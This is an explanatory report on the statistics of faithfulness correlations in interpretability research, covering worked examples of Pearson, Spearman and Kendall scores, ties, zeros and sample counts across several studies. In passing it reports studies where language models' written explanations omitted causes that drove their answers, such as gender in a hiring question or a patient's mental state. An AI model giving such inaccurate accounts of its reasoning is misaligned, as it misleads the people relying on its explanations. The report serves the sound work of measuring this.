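# Statistical reliability of faithfulness correlations computed over a handful of causes

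## How a faithfulness correlation is computed

A faithfulness correlation is a score for explanations of what an AI model did. It comes from interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that studies why neural networks produce the outputs they do. An explanation in this field is often a list of items, such as the words of a prompt, with a number for how much each one mattered, and these numbers can be wrong. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, use "faithfulness" to mean how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behavior on a given input. They give examples of people who depend on it, such as a clinician checking whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, or a US lender that must by law state its principal reasons for refusing credit.

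One way to check an explanation that scores a list of causes is to change each cause in turn, record how much the model's output changes, and correlate those changes with the scores. Shanklin and colleagues compare this criterion with seven others and prove that some of the eight rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

### Causes, interventions and effects

In this report, a cause is anything whose influence on a model's output someone wants to score. It can be a token (a word or piece of a word in the prompt), a concept such as a job candidate's age, or one step in an AI agent's run. It can also be something inside the network, such as an attention head or a feature. An attention head carries information from one position in the text to another. A feature is a pattern of internal activity, usually one that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, has learned to separate from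 the rest. The causes used to compute one correlation form the cause set, and n is the number of causes in that set. In many studies, n is between four and twenty.

The number that an explanation attaches to a cause is its claimed importance. The other number, the measured effect, takes an experiment. The researcher intervenes: reruns the model with one cause changed and everything else left alone, and records the change in the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of models, write the effect on a single input as

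effect = M(original run) − M(run with the cause changed)

where M is any single number that captures the behavior of interest, say the probability of the model's answer.

There are several ways to change a cause. Ablation removes it. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) ablate a feature of the small language model GPT-2 by setting its activation to zero while the model processes a sentence from a film review. They then subtract the logit for "awful" from the logit for "wonderful". Logits are the raw scores a model gives possible next words before converting them into probabilities. The baseline run also passes through the autoencoder, but without any edit, so that the autoencoder's copying errors do not count as an effect of the feature. They also try steering, which adds a chosen amount to the activation. Patching overwrites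 the activation with the value that the same component took on a different input.

An intervention can also change the prompt. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) use a second language model to rewrite a question so that one concept changes and the rest stays the same. They measure the concept's effect as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tested model's answer distributions after and before the change, averaged over the concept's alternative values. This divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Claimed importance is the rate at which the tested model's written explanations cite the concept as an influence.

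In the paper's opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a man of 54 and a woman of 26 for a nursing job. Across 100 trials, it picked the woman 74% of the time. When only the genders were swapped, it picked the 54-year-old, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age in 62% of cases in the first version and 72% in the second, but never cited gender. So gender had a large measured effect but a claimed importance of zero.

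### Why a correlation

The two numbers usually have no common unit, so subtracting one from the other would not be meaningful. This is true of a rate of mention and a divergence between answer distributions. It is also true in *DifFRACT* (2026), a study that traces how features inside an image generator affect one another. Its predicted influences are pure numbers, while its measured effects are in units of activation, and the paper gives this as its reason for using correlations. A correlation avoids the problem because it ignores units and overall scale, but it therefore gives an explanation whose numbers are all ten times too large the same score as a well-calibrated one.

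Comparing explanations with each other cannot replace measuring effects experimentally. Xie and Al-Moubayed found that three standard methods of assigning importance agreed with one another moderately to strongly, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. But most of the methods' correlations with measured effects were no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

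### The two founding metrics

Researchers were already testing relevance scores by removing features when Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) introduced a correlation for this purpose in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. For each of many inputs, they remove each feature, measure the drop in the probability of the predicted class, and correlate the drops with the relevance scores. In the networks they proposed, a researcher can remove a feature cleanly by setting its coefficient to zero. They acknowledge that removal is messier in other models (a removed pixel still has to have some color). The metric later became known as the faithfulness estimate. The paper does not specify which correlation coefficient it uses, but a catalogue of such metrics at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists it as Pearson's.

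The second metric works on groups of features. Ancona and colleagues (2017) used a forerunner of it in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. They noticed that removing features one at a time can mislead. If an image has many white pixels in one area, deleting any one of them may do nothing, while deleting several together lowers the output. They drew one hundred random subsets of a fixed size from each input and computed Pearson's correlation between the summed attributions of a subset and the change in output when they removed it. They then averaged the correlations over a thousand inputs from each dataset.

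Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, made this the definition of faithfulness itself. For subsets S of one fixed size,

faithfulness = correlation over S of ( sum of claimed importance in S , output − output with S at a baseline value )

They concede that a random sample of subsets may give an inaccurate estimate.

Using subsets of components adds points to the scatter plot. Six components, for example, make fifteen pairs. If effects add, so that removing two components together has the same effect as the sum of removing each separately, then the correlation over all fifteen pairs equals the correlation over the six single components, whatever the values are. This is because summing over subsets of equal size multiplies the covariance and both variances by the same factor, which cancels in the correlation. The fifteen points therefore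 add no information to the six, and subsets are worth testing only where causes interact.

### Three coefficients on six components

The running example below has six components and invented numbers. An explanation gives most of the importance to component 1, some to component 3 and none to the others. A researcher ablates each component and records the drop in a logit difference.

| Component | Claimed importance (x) | Measured effect (y) | Rank of x | Rank of y |
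|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2 |

Component 2 is in the position of gender in the nursing question: it has the second-largest effect, and the explanation leaves it out.

Pearson's r measures how closely the points follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, with 1 for a perfect rising line:

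r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

Here x̄ and ȳ are the two means, 0.2 and 0.12. The deviations of x from its mean are 0.7, −0.2, 0.1, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2, and those of y are 0.38, 0.08, −0.10, −0.12, −0.12 and −0.12. Multiplied pair by pair and added up, they give

0.266 − 0.016 − 0.010 + 0.024 + 0.024 + 0.024 = 0.312

The squared deviations sum to 0.66 for x and 0.204 for y. So r = 0.312 / √(0.66 · 0.204) = 0.312 / 0.367 = 0.85. Component 1 alone supplies 0.266 of the 0.312. (If either list were constant, the denominator would be zero and there would be no score, a case that needs its own treatment later.)

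Spearman's rho applies the same formula to ranks, with the smallest value ranked 1. Tied values each get a midrank, the average of the ranks they occupy. The four components with a claimed importance of zero occupy ranks 1 to 4, so each gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.5. The three zero effects occupy ranks 1 to 3, so each gets 2. Both columns of ranks have mean 3.5. The products of the deviations sum to 10, and the squared deviations sum to 12.5 for claimed importance and 15.5 for effects, so rho = 10 / √(12.5 · 15.5) = 0.72. Many textbooks give a shortcut, 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a component's two ranks. It is exact only when there are no ties, and here it gives 0.77.

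Kendall's tau-b works by comparing components two at a time. A pair is concordant if the component with the higher claimed importance also has the larger effect, and discordant if it has the smaller one. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

tau-b = (C − D) / √( (N − Tx)(N − Ty) )

where N = n(n − 1)/2 is the number of all pairs, Tx the number that tie on claimed importance and Ty the number that tie on effect. Six components make 15 pairs. Component 1 is ahead of the other five on both lists, which gives five concordant pairs, and component 3 is ahead of components 4, 5 and 6, which gives three more. Components 2 and 3 are the one discordant pair. The four zeros in x make 6 tied pairs and the three zeros in y make 3. So tau-b = (8 − 1) / √(9 · 12) = 7 / 10.39 = 0.67. Three of the fifteen pairs tie on both lists, because components 4, 5 and 6 are joint zeros, with nothing claimed and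 nothing measured; whether they belong in the calculation at all is a question for later.

Pearson's r is sensitive mainly to the few largest values, while rho and tau-b are sensitive to changes in order among the small ones. Multiplying the effect of component 1 by ten, to 5.0, raises r to 0.94 but leaves rho and tau-b unchanged, because the order is the same. Suppose instead that component 1 keeps its original effect and component 4 has an effect of 0.03 rather than zero, a change that could easily be measurement noise. Pearson's r still rounds to 0.85, but rho drops to 0.51 and tau-b to 0.45, because component 4 now ranks above component 3 and is no longer tied with the other zeros. Of the two rank measures, tau-b is easier to explain, since it depends only on how many pairs the explanation puts in the right order.

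The same split appears in real data. For 86 target features, *DifFRACT* compares predicted influence with measured effect over all ordered pairs of the top 30 features. Among targets in the part of the network that handles the image, the median Pearson correlation is 0.78 and the median Spearman is 0.69. The gap is wider for the part that handles the text prompt, where the medians are 0.76 and 0.56. *DifFRACT* gives the explanation just described, that a few strong pairs agree well and dominate r, while pairs with similar, low predicted influence can differ tenfold in actual effect. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), which scores single tokens, found lower correlations when every token of a response entered the calculation. The paper's plausible guess is that most tokens had attributions so low that noise had a larger effect.

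Before computing the correlation, the researcher has to decide whether to keep signs. Some causes push an output up and others push it down, and an explanation can get the sizes right but the directions wrong. Xie and Al-Moubayed compute Spearman's rho both ways over 116 features, using steering. SHAP, one of the attribution methods they test, spreads a prediction over its inputs by a rule from game theory. It scores 0.26 on size and −0.05 on direction. The plain weights of a linear classifier trained on the same features score 0.10 on size and 0.41 on direction, so the choice determines which explanation ranks as more faithful. The six-component example uses only sizes.

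### Null hypotheses, p-values and intervals

Papers often report a p-value or a confidence interval with the score, because the score could be high by chance.

A null hypothesis is the account of the data that a test is meant to rule out, here normally that the explanation's numbers are unrelated to the measured effects. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a score at least as far from zero as the one observed (or at least as high, if the researcher only cares about positive scores). A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis, but it is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A large p-value does not show that the explanation is worthless, because with few causes even a good explanation can easily produce one. In the comparison just described, SHAP's score of 0.26 on size had a p-value of 0.011 after adjustment for the number of tests,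 and the classifier weights' score of 0.10 had a p-value of 0.49. The first result is decent evidence of a weak relation, while the second is compatible with either no relation or a weak one.

A 95% confidence interval is a range around the score. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true value. A wide interval means that the data give only an imprecise estimate of that value.

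Both ideas depend on imagining the study repeated, so the analyst has to specify what would change between repetitions. It could be the prompts, the choice of causes, the runs behind each measured effect or, in a permutation test, only which claimed importance goes with which cause. The default formulas in statistical software build in an answer without stating it, and they rest on assumptions that six components, half of them zeros on both lists, may not meet.

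### Without component 1

Matton and colleagues use Pearson's r over the concepts of each question, and they warn that with few concepts per question the estimates can be unreliable. The six components show how bad this can get. Take component 1 out and leave the other five exactly as they were. The means fall to 0.06 for claimed importance and 0.044 for effect. The products of the deviations now sum to −0.0072 and the squares to 0.072 and 0.0307, so

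r = −0.0072 / √(0.072 · 0.0307) = −0.15

The rank measures fall less, rho to 0.40 and tau-b to 0.38. They stay positive because component 3 still ranks above the three components that have neither importance nor effect. Component 2 pulls r below zero because its effect is ten times that of component 3 but the explanation gives it no importance.

The r = 0.85 for the full set is arithmetically correct, but it could mean either that the explanation is roughly right about what drives the output or only that it found the one most obvious component.

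## What published scores count as one observation

The r of 0.85 for the six components is based on six points, as the table of values shows. In published scores, n is harder to identify because a study has several numbers that could be mistaken for it. For example, a study may have run hundreds of prompts, sampled fifty answers to each and ablated a few dozen features. The first check on a reported correlation is therefore to find out what one point in its scatter plot represents.

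### Three designs

A per-example correlation is computed over the causes of one example, so each point is a cause and n is the number of causes in that prompt or run. A study with m examples has m scores, and papers usually report their mean.

An averaged-effects correlation also has one point per cause. The researcher measures each cause on many prompts, averages its effects and computes a single correlation. This requires the same causes to be present for every prompt. Attention heads are, but most concepts in one exam question don't appear in the next.

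A pooled correlation puts points from many examples into one plot. In the simplest case each example supplies one point, and n equals m.

Per-example and pooled correlations can have opposite signs on the same data. Suppose two prompts have two causes each. In prompt A, the claimed effects are 0.8 and 0.9, and the measured effects are 0.5 and 0.4. In prompt B, the claimed effects are 0.1 and 0.2, and the measured effects are 0.1 and 0. The order is wrong within both prompts, so both per-example correlations are −1. Yet the pooled correlation over all four points is 0.93, because both the claimed and measured effects are larger in prompt A. An explanation can therefore have a high pooled score and still be useless for telling apart the causes of any one output.

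Averaging effects across prompts can also hide them. A component that raises the output by 0.2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half has an average effect of zero, even though it changes the output on every prompt. Averaging absolute values avoids this cancellation, but it also stops measurement noise from cancelling.

### More prompts, the same six causes

Suppose the effects in the six-component example are true averages over all prompts, and each component's effect varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single prompt would not be enough to distinguish component 3, whose average effect is 0.02, from the three components whose average effect is zero. The standard error of an average over m prompts is 0.1/√m, which is 0.01 for a hundred prompts and 0.001 for ten thousand. With ten thousand prompts, component 3's effect is clearly above zero and the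 order of the effects is reliable.

The correlation is still computed over six points. As m grows, r settles at 0.85, or at −0.15 without component 1. Ten thousand prompts make both numbers more precise, but they can't show how well the explanation would do on a seventh component.

Entering all the single-prompt measurements as separate observations is a mistake. With a hundred prompts, the six components give 600 points, in which each claimed importance appears a hundred times. If every prompt gave identical effects, r would stay at 0.85, but the p-value from the default formula would fall from 0.03 to far below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. With the prompt-to-prompt scatter just assumed, r would drop to about 0.75, and the p-value would still be extremely small. The formula treats the points as 600 independent draws, but the claimed importances have only six values.

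The relevant count depends on what the reader wants to generalize to. It is the number of prompts if the reader wants to generalize to new prompts with the same components, and the number of components if the reader wants to generalize to other components. If the six components are the only ones of interest, 0.85 describes them, and they are not a sample of a larger set.

### Attribution graphs

Some of the best-known faithfulness correlations come from attribution graphs, which map how features inside a network influence one another and predict the strength of each path. In 2025, Anthropic tested its attribution graphs for language models by ablating every feature in a graph and measuring the effect on downstream features. The Spearman correlation between predicted influence and measured effect averaged 0.72 over 20 prompts.

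*DifFRACT* applies the method to the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] and gives enough detail to count the observations. Each of its 86 graphs explains one target feature, on one prompt and at one generation step. The top 30 features of a graph form 30 × 29 = 870 ordered pairs, which together give one correlation. The measured effects come from ablating the 30 features one at a time and recording how much the input to each of the other 29 changes. The mean Spearman correlation is 0.68 (range 0.35 to 0.90) for the 51 graphs whose target is in the image part of the network, and 0.545 (range 0.32 to 0.73) for the 35 graphs with text targets.

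There are fewer than 870 independent observations. Influence in the generator runs only from earlier layers to later ones, so for any two features, there is no effect to predict or measure in at least one direction. That leaves at most 435 informative pairs, and the study drops those whose predicted and measured effects are both practically zero. The remaining pairs overlap, since the 29 effects of one ablated feature all come from the same intervention. A flaw in that ablation would affect all 29. The thirty features may not all be different, because the study counts a feature separately at each position in the image or prompt where it is active. It is safer to count each intervention as one observation, which gives thirty per graph. That is still a fairly large cause set by the standards of this literature.

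The other count is the number of graphs, which is limited by how the researchers chose them. *DifFRACT* acknowledges that its 86 targets come from its own case studies and are not an independent sample, so the mean of 0.68 describes graphs that the researchers found interesting enough to build. The paper fairly calls its image result comparable to Anthropic's 0.72. A gap of 0.04 can't rank the methods, because scores for single graphs are scattered over half the scale and the two ablation procedures differ in detail.

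In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the researchers built graphs for the same 30 targets with both a small and a large computing budget. The mean Spearman correlation rose from 0.658 with the small budget to 0.691 with the large one. Because each target serves as its own control, the scatter between targets matters much less here. Judging whether the gain is real requires the spread of the 30 differences, which the paper does not report.

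### Sixty-four components, one preference pair

A score can also be computed over many causes but very few examples. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for studying reward models, the networks that grade a language model's responses during training. Two such models, Skywork and ArmoRM, each have 32 layers, and each layer has an attention part and an MLP part, so each model has 64 components. A component's claimed importance is the amount it adds directly to the final grade. To measure the component's effect, Nadaf takes a preference pair (two responses to one prompt, one of which people preferred), replaces the component's activity on the preferred response with its activity on the other, and records the change in the grade.

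The abstract mentions about 695 preference pairs per model and then states the main finding, that direct contribution does not predict causal importance. But the correlations behind that finding come from the first preference pair in each of three categories:

| Category | Skywork, Spearman (p) | ArmoRM, Spearman (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 (0.0002) | −0.282 (0.024) |
| Correctness | −0.255 (0.042) | 0.125 (0.325) |
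| Safety | −0.067 (0.598) | 0.075 (0.556) |

The reported means, −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, are each averages of three numbers. The samples are probably this small because swapping all 64 components takes about half an hour per pair on one high-end graphics processor, so all 695 pairs would take nearly 350 hours for each model. Computing the direct contributions takes ten seconds per pair.

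The p-value of 0.0002 was computed over the 64 components on one pair of responses. It is good evidence that the two lists are negatively related on that pair, but it is not evidence about other pairs. The contributions are fairly stable across pairs. In Skywork, the MLP of the last layer is among the top ten on at least 198 of 200 pairs in each of these categories. The effects of swapping may not be as stable, since the components with the largest effects were in the earliest layers on the helpfulness pair and in the attention parts of layers 9 to 14 on the correctness pair. Nadaf says that the single numbers are point estimates and considers the overall conclusion robust across the six combinations. Six cases are enough to show that direct contribution can fail badly as a guide to causal importance, but too few to establish that the typical correlation is negative.

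The choice of coefficient can matter even with 64 components. On ArmoRM's correctness pair, Pearson's r is 0.42 (p = 0.0005), while the Spearman correlation on the same points is 0.125. Nadaf attributes the difference to single extreme components.

### A few concepts per question

Matton and colleagues define a question's faithfulness as the Pearson correlation over its concepts, and a dataset's score as the mean over its questions. They apply this to 30 questions that invite social stereotyping, which average 4.5 concepts each, and to 30 medical exam questions, which average 10.5.

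For the stereotyping questions, each tested model gave 50 responses to every original and edited question, 14,900 in total. These responses make the estimates of the effects of 134 concepts more precise, but the correlation for a typical question still has only four or five points.

One question describes a wheelchair user typing on a laptop and a jogger writing in a notebook, and asks who is productive. Its three concepts are what the two people are doing, where they are, and their physical abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations always cite the activity and never the other two, so the claimed importance is 1, 0 and 0. The measured effects, to two decimals, are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02. Pearson's r on those figures is 1, even though changing any of the concepts had little effect. GPT-4o has the same claims and the same first two effects, but its third effect is 0.03 instead of 0.02, which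 lowers r to 0.5.

The published scores for the question are 0.82 and 0.80. They differ from these hand calculations partly because of rounding and partly because Matton and colleagues estimate all the questions jointly, which pulls each score toward the others. Both scores have a 90% credible interval (a range that holds the true value with 90% probability, given the model's assumptions) of 0.21 to 1.00.

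High scores can also depend on one concept. Five of the stereotyping questions have an objective answer, and all three tested models score 0.95 on them. One of these questions asks who stayed in the car after an accident, and the text says that one of the two people stayed in the driver's seat. GPT-3.5's answers to it depend on what the people did, with an effect of 3.14, while the other three concepts have effects of 0.04 or less. The explanations correctly cite only what the people did, which is reassuring. But without that concept, the claimed importance of the other three would all be zero, and the correlation would be undefined.

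For whole datasets the results are:

| Tested model | Stereotyping questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 [0.42, 1.00] | 0.50 [0.18, 0.77] |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 [0.28, 0.91] | 0.30 [0.01, 0.59] |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 [0.24, 0.86] | 0.34 [0.05, 0.65] |

The brackets again contain 90% credible intervals. Matton and colleagues may be right that the oldest model gives the most faithful explanations, but the intervals overlap over most of their length. The paper doesn't report an interval on the difference between two models, which might be narrower than the overlap suggests because all the models answered the same questions.

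The researchers also checked whether 30 questions were enough. They drew 1,000 random resamples of 5 to 30 questions and found that with 15 or more questions, the mean score moved by no more than 0.03 and the models kept their order. This is weaker support than it seems, because the average over many resamples of the same 30 questions must be close to the score for those 30. The spread between resamples is more informative, but neither the average nor the spread shows what would happen with more concepts per question.

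The paper's more specific findings do not depend on the correlation. In one question, about a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, the models mostly declined to say who was incompetent. When the researchers removed the men's wealth, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o often picked the man who had asked for help, though their earlier explanations had attributed their refusals to the question's ambiguity and hardly ever mentioned wealth. In a medical question, the patient's mental state had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude's explanations never cited it. They always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. These findings compare fifty responses before a change with fifty after it, so having only a few concepts in the question does not make them less reliable.

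### Three changes per text

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) use the order of the effects without computing a correlation. They generate texts, such as job applicants' personal statements, from an explicit causal model, so they can change one concept, let the change carry through to whatever depends on it, and regenerate the text. Their score, order-faithfulness, is the share of pairs of concept changes in the same text for which the explanation matches the measurement of which change raises the predicted probability of a given answer more.

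Each test text gets three randomly chosen concept changes, which make three comparisons. With so few, one text's score means little, and the researchers average over all the texts, roughly 310 to 440 per dataset judging by the datasets' sizes. The best explanation method finds a similar text with a different value of the concept and takes the difference between the model's two predictions. It scores 0.74 across three datasets and five tested models. If there are no ties, random guessing would score about 0.5 and Kendall's tau is twice the score minus one, so 0.74 corresponds to a tau of 0.48. Another method, which asks a language model to rewrite the text and uses the change in prediction as the explanation, scores 0.49, about the same as guessing.

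The large number of texts supports the claim that one method orders effects better than another on texts like these. Toker and colleagues give no intervals with these averages, but the best method comes first on all three datasets, with averages of 0.76, 0.75 and 0.72.

They also compute a global version, which averages each change's effect over the texts, derives one importance value per concept and checks whether an explanation ranks the concepts correctly. The observations in this averaged-effects design are the concepts, and each dataset's causal model has only eight or slightly more. In the cases they show, every method they tested missed at least one of the three most important concepts. Additional texts would help only to separate concepts with nearly equal effects. In a related measurement, Llama 3.1's average sensitivity to a nurse's race, gender and age when predicting workplace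 violence was 0.224, 0.227 and 0.226 respectively. Enough texts would settle that order, but an order-based score would then give it as much weight as the order of two concepts with very different effects.

### Test cases as observations

In the correlational counterfactual test, which Siegel and colleagues proposed in 2024, a researcher inserts a word into a question, measures how far the model's answer probabilities shift, and checks whether the model's explanation mentions the word. Each insertion is one observation, with the shift as the measured effect and a 1 or 0 for the mention as the claimed importance. The test computes a single correlation over the whole test set, so n can run into the thousands.

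A 2025 variant needs no probabilities. It records only whether the answer changed, and correlates two yes-or-no variables with the phi coefficient, which is Pearson's r for that case. Write a for the number of cases in which the answer changed and the explanation mentions the word, b for changed but not mentioned, c for unchanged but mentioned, and d for neither. Then

phi = (ad − bc) / √( (a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d) )

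Suppose the answer changes in 100 of 1,000 invented test cases, and the explanation mentions the word in 60 of those 100 and in 240 of the other 900. Then phi = (60 · 660 − 40 · 240) / √(100 · 900 · 300 · 700) = 0.22. With a thousand cases this figure is fairly precise, but it isn't easy to interpret, because phi can reach 1 only when mentions are exactly as common as changes. If the explanations had mentioned the word in all 100 cases where it changed the answer, and in 200 others to keep the total at 300, phi would still be only 0.51.

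Counting test cases can also overstate n. A thousand insertions are close to a thousand independent observations when each goes into a different question. Twenty insertions into each of fifty questions give far fewer, because a model that has low confidence in its answer to a question will tend to change it whichever word is inserted.

Matton and colleagues raise the separate objections that the test edits single words, while explanations usually refer to broader concepts, and that it examines the explanation of the edited question, which may differ from that of the original. A high pooled score means that, across many questions, explanations tend to mention the words that matter. Checking whether one explanation names the right causes for one answer requires a per-example score, for which n is again small.

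### The scores side by side

| Score | Points per score (n) | Examples (m) | Coefficient and result | Zeros | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's attribution graphs | Pairs of features, every feature in the graph ablated | 20 prompts | Spearman, mean 0.72 | No rule given | None |
| *DifFRACT*, image targets | 30 ablated features, at most 435 informative pairs | 51 graphs | Spearman, mean 0.68 | Drops pairs with both values near zero | Range 0.35 to 0.90 |
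| *DifFRACT*, text targets | The same | 35 graphs | Spearman, mean 0.545 | The same | Range 0.32 to 0.73 |
| Nadaf | 64 components | 1 preference pair per score, 6 scores | Spearman, −0.445 to 0.125 | Keeps all components | p-values |
| Matton and colleagues, stereotyping | 4.5 concepts on average | 30 questions | Pearson, 0.56 to 0.75 | Keeps them | 90% credible intervals |
| Matton and colleagues, medical | 10.5 concepts on average | 30 questions | Pearson, 0.30 to 0.50 | Keeps them | 90% credible intervals |
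| Toker and colleagues, single texts | 3 concept changes | About 310 to 440 texts per dataset | Share of comparisons in the right order, best 0.74 | No rule for ties given | None with the averages |
| Correlational counterfactual test | One per test case, up to thousands | The whole test set | Pearson, or phi in the 2025 variant | A word not mentioned counts as 0 | Varies by study |

Matton and colleagues' scores for single questions, especially those about stereotyping, rest on few causes, as do both versions of order-faithfulness. Averaging over questions or texts makes the dataset figures more stable, but the score for any one question remains just as uncertain. The attribution-graph scores rest on dozens of ablated features or more, though the features within a graph are not independent. Nadaf's scores use enough components but too few preference pairs. Only the counterfactual test has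 the many independent observations that the usual formulas assume, provided that its test cases come from different questions.

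## Ties, zeros and scores that cannot be computed

In the running example, four of the six claimed importances and three of the six measured effects are zero. This many zeros is typical, because explanations usually name only a few causes and most features in a network do nothing on any one input. Every rank correlation needs a rule for equal values, and the analyst must also decide which zeros to include in the cause set. Either choice can change a score by more than the difference in score between the explanations that papers compare.

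### What a zero can mean

Some effects are structural zeros, meaning they are zero by construction. Ablating an inactive feature changes nothing, and ablating a feature in a late layer cannot affect an earlier layer. The researcher knows the result before running the experiment, so the experiment tests the explanation only if the explanation claims that the cause mattered.

Other zeros are unresolved, meaning that the measurement may have been too coarse to show a real effect. If a researcher samples fifty answers before a change and fifty after it, the smallest difference that can appear is one answer, or 0.02. A true shift of 0.005 will come out either as zero or as something several times too large. If the effects in the running example were shares of this kind instead of logit differences, component 3's effect of 0.02 would be a single answer. Had that answer been different, component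 3 would tie with components 4, 5 and 6, and rho would drop from 0.72 to 0.50. An unresolved zero means only that the effect is smaller than the resolution, so any other effect that small should tie with it. Measuring a probability instead of counting sampled answers removes many of these zeros.

The two lists agree about a joint zero, such as component 4, but the agreement may be cheap. The effect may be a structural zero, and the claim may be zero only because the explanation method never considered the cause. The number of joint zeros also depends on the researcher, who can always add more irrelevant components to the cause set. (A cutoff that sets small values to zero makes further zeros, on either list.)

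### The highest score that ties allow

When the two lists have different patterns of ties, neither Spearman's rho nor tau-b can reach 1. Sorting both lists from largest to smallest, pairing them in that order and computing the coefficient gives the maximum for any assignment of the same claimed values. For the six components, this moves the claim of 0.3 from component 3 to component 2. The products of the rank deviations then sum to 12.5, so the maximum rho is 12.5 / √(12.5 · 15.5) = 0.90. The maximum tau-b is 9 / √(9 · 12) = 0.87. Pearson's r could still reach 0.997, because component 3's effect is so close to zero that giving it a claim of zero barely lowers r.

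The maximum rho can be much lower for an explanation that singles out one cause. With four causes and four different effects, the claims have ranks 4, 2, 2 and 2, and the maximum is 3/√15 = 0.775. Only three other scores are possible: 0.258 if the chosen cause has the second-largest effect, −0.258 if it has the third-largest and −0.775 if it has the smallest. For n causes with different effects, the maximum is √(3/(n + 1)), which is 0.52 for ten causes and 0.38 for twenty. A reader would probably judge an explanation with a rho of 0.38 to be poor, even though it had correctly named the most important of twenty causes.

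An average over examples with different numbers of causes therefore mixes different ceilings. Reporting the ceiling next to the score shows this. Dividing the score by its ceiling would give the six components 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80, but it would also give a perfect 1 to an explanation that names only the top cause out of twenty. That is fair only if the explanation's format allows only one cause.

### Joint zeros raise the score

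Without the three joint zeros, the running example has three components. Their ranks are 3, 1, 2 by claim and 3, 2, 1 by effect, so rho is 0.50. Including the joint zeros raises rho to 0.72. Adding twenty more components with no claim and no effect raises it to 0.80, even though the explanation has not changed and still gives component 2 no importance.

As joint zeros accumulate, rho approaches a limit that depends only on which values are nonzero:

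limit = (causes nonzero on both lists) / √( (causes with a nonzero claim) · (causes with a nonzero effect) )

Here that is 2 / √(2 · 3) = 0.82. Near the limit, rho measures whether the explanation identifies which causes have any effect, and the order among those causes hardly matters.

The attribution graphs in *DifFRACT* would have had this problem on a large scale if the study had not discarded every pair in which both values are below 10⁻¹². Influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones, so at least 435 of the 870 ordered pairs in each graph are joint zeros by construction. If 435 pairs are joint zeros and the other 435 have nonzero values on both lists, a rho of R over the nonzero pairs becomes very nearly (6 + R)/7 over all 870. An R of 0.68 would become 0.95. Even random predictions, with an R of 0, would score 0.86 if they were zero for the impossible influences.

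The rule drops a pair only when both values are tiny, so it keeps pairs where the graph predicts an influence that the ablation doesn't find, or the ablation finds one that the graph doesn't predict. But the threshold is so low that an effect of one millionth is kept and gets its own rank, even though the image generator computes in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. The comparison with Anthropic's 0.72 also depends on whether Anthropic left out the impossible pairs, and no rule is given for them.

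### An advantage made of zeros

Xie and Al-Moubayed found a large effect of this kind in their results. They asked whether an explanation computed for one sentence predicts the effects of ablation in that sentence better than an average explanation does.

Their sparse autoencoder splits the activity of layer 7 of GPT-2 Small into 32,768 features. They trained a probe (a simple classifier) on these features to predict whether a film review is positive, then used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output. The local score comes from a single sentence, and the global score is the average over 2,000 sentences.

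For each of 100 sentences, they took the 20 features with the largest local scores and the 20 with the largest global scores, ignoring signs. The two groups can overlap, so a cause set has between 20 and 40 features. They ablated each feature in turn, then correlated the sizes of the scores with the sizes of the effects on GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". They then repeated the calculation using only the features active in the sentence. The table gives mean Spearman correlations for a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer.

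| Probe | Features included | Local | Global | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All | 0.414 | −0.269 | 0.682 |
| Linear | Active only | 0.202 | 0.285 | −0.083 |
| Hidden layer | All | 0.345 | −0.223 | 0.568 |
| Hidden layer | Active only | 0.077 | 0.371 | −0.295 |

With all features included, local scores were better than global scores on all 100 sentences. With only active features included, the two did not clearly differ for the linear probe (p = 0.07), and global scores were clearly better with the hidden layer.

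The way the sets were built lowers the global correlation. Many features with high global scores are included for those scores but are inactive in any given sentence, so ablating them has exactly zero effect. Local scores are high mostly for active features, which are the only ones that ablation can affect.

An invented example shows how much this can change the scores. Three active features have effects of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and three inactive ones have effects of zero. A global explanation puts the active features in the correct order but ranks all the inactive ones above them, because they matter in other sentences, so its rho is −0.70. A local explanation ranks the active features above the inactive ones but reverses the order of the active features, and its rho is 0.70. Without the inactive features, the global explanation scores 1 and the local one scores −1.

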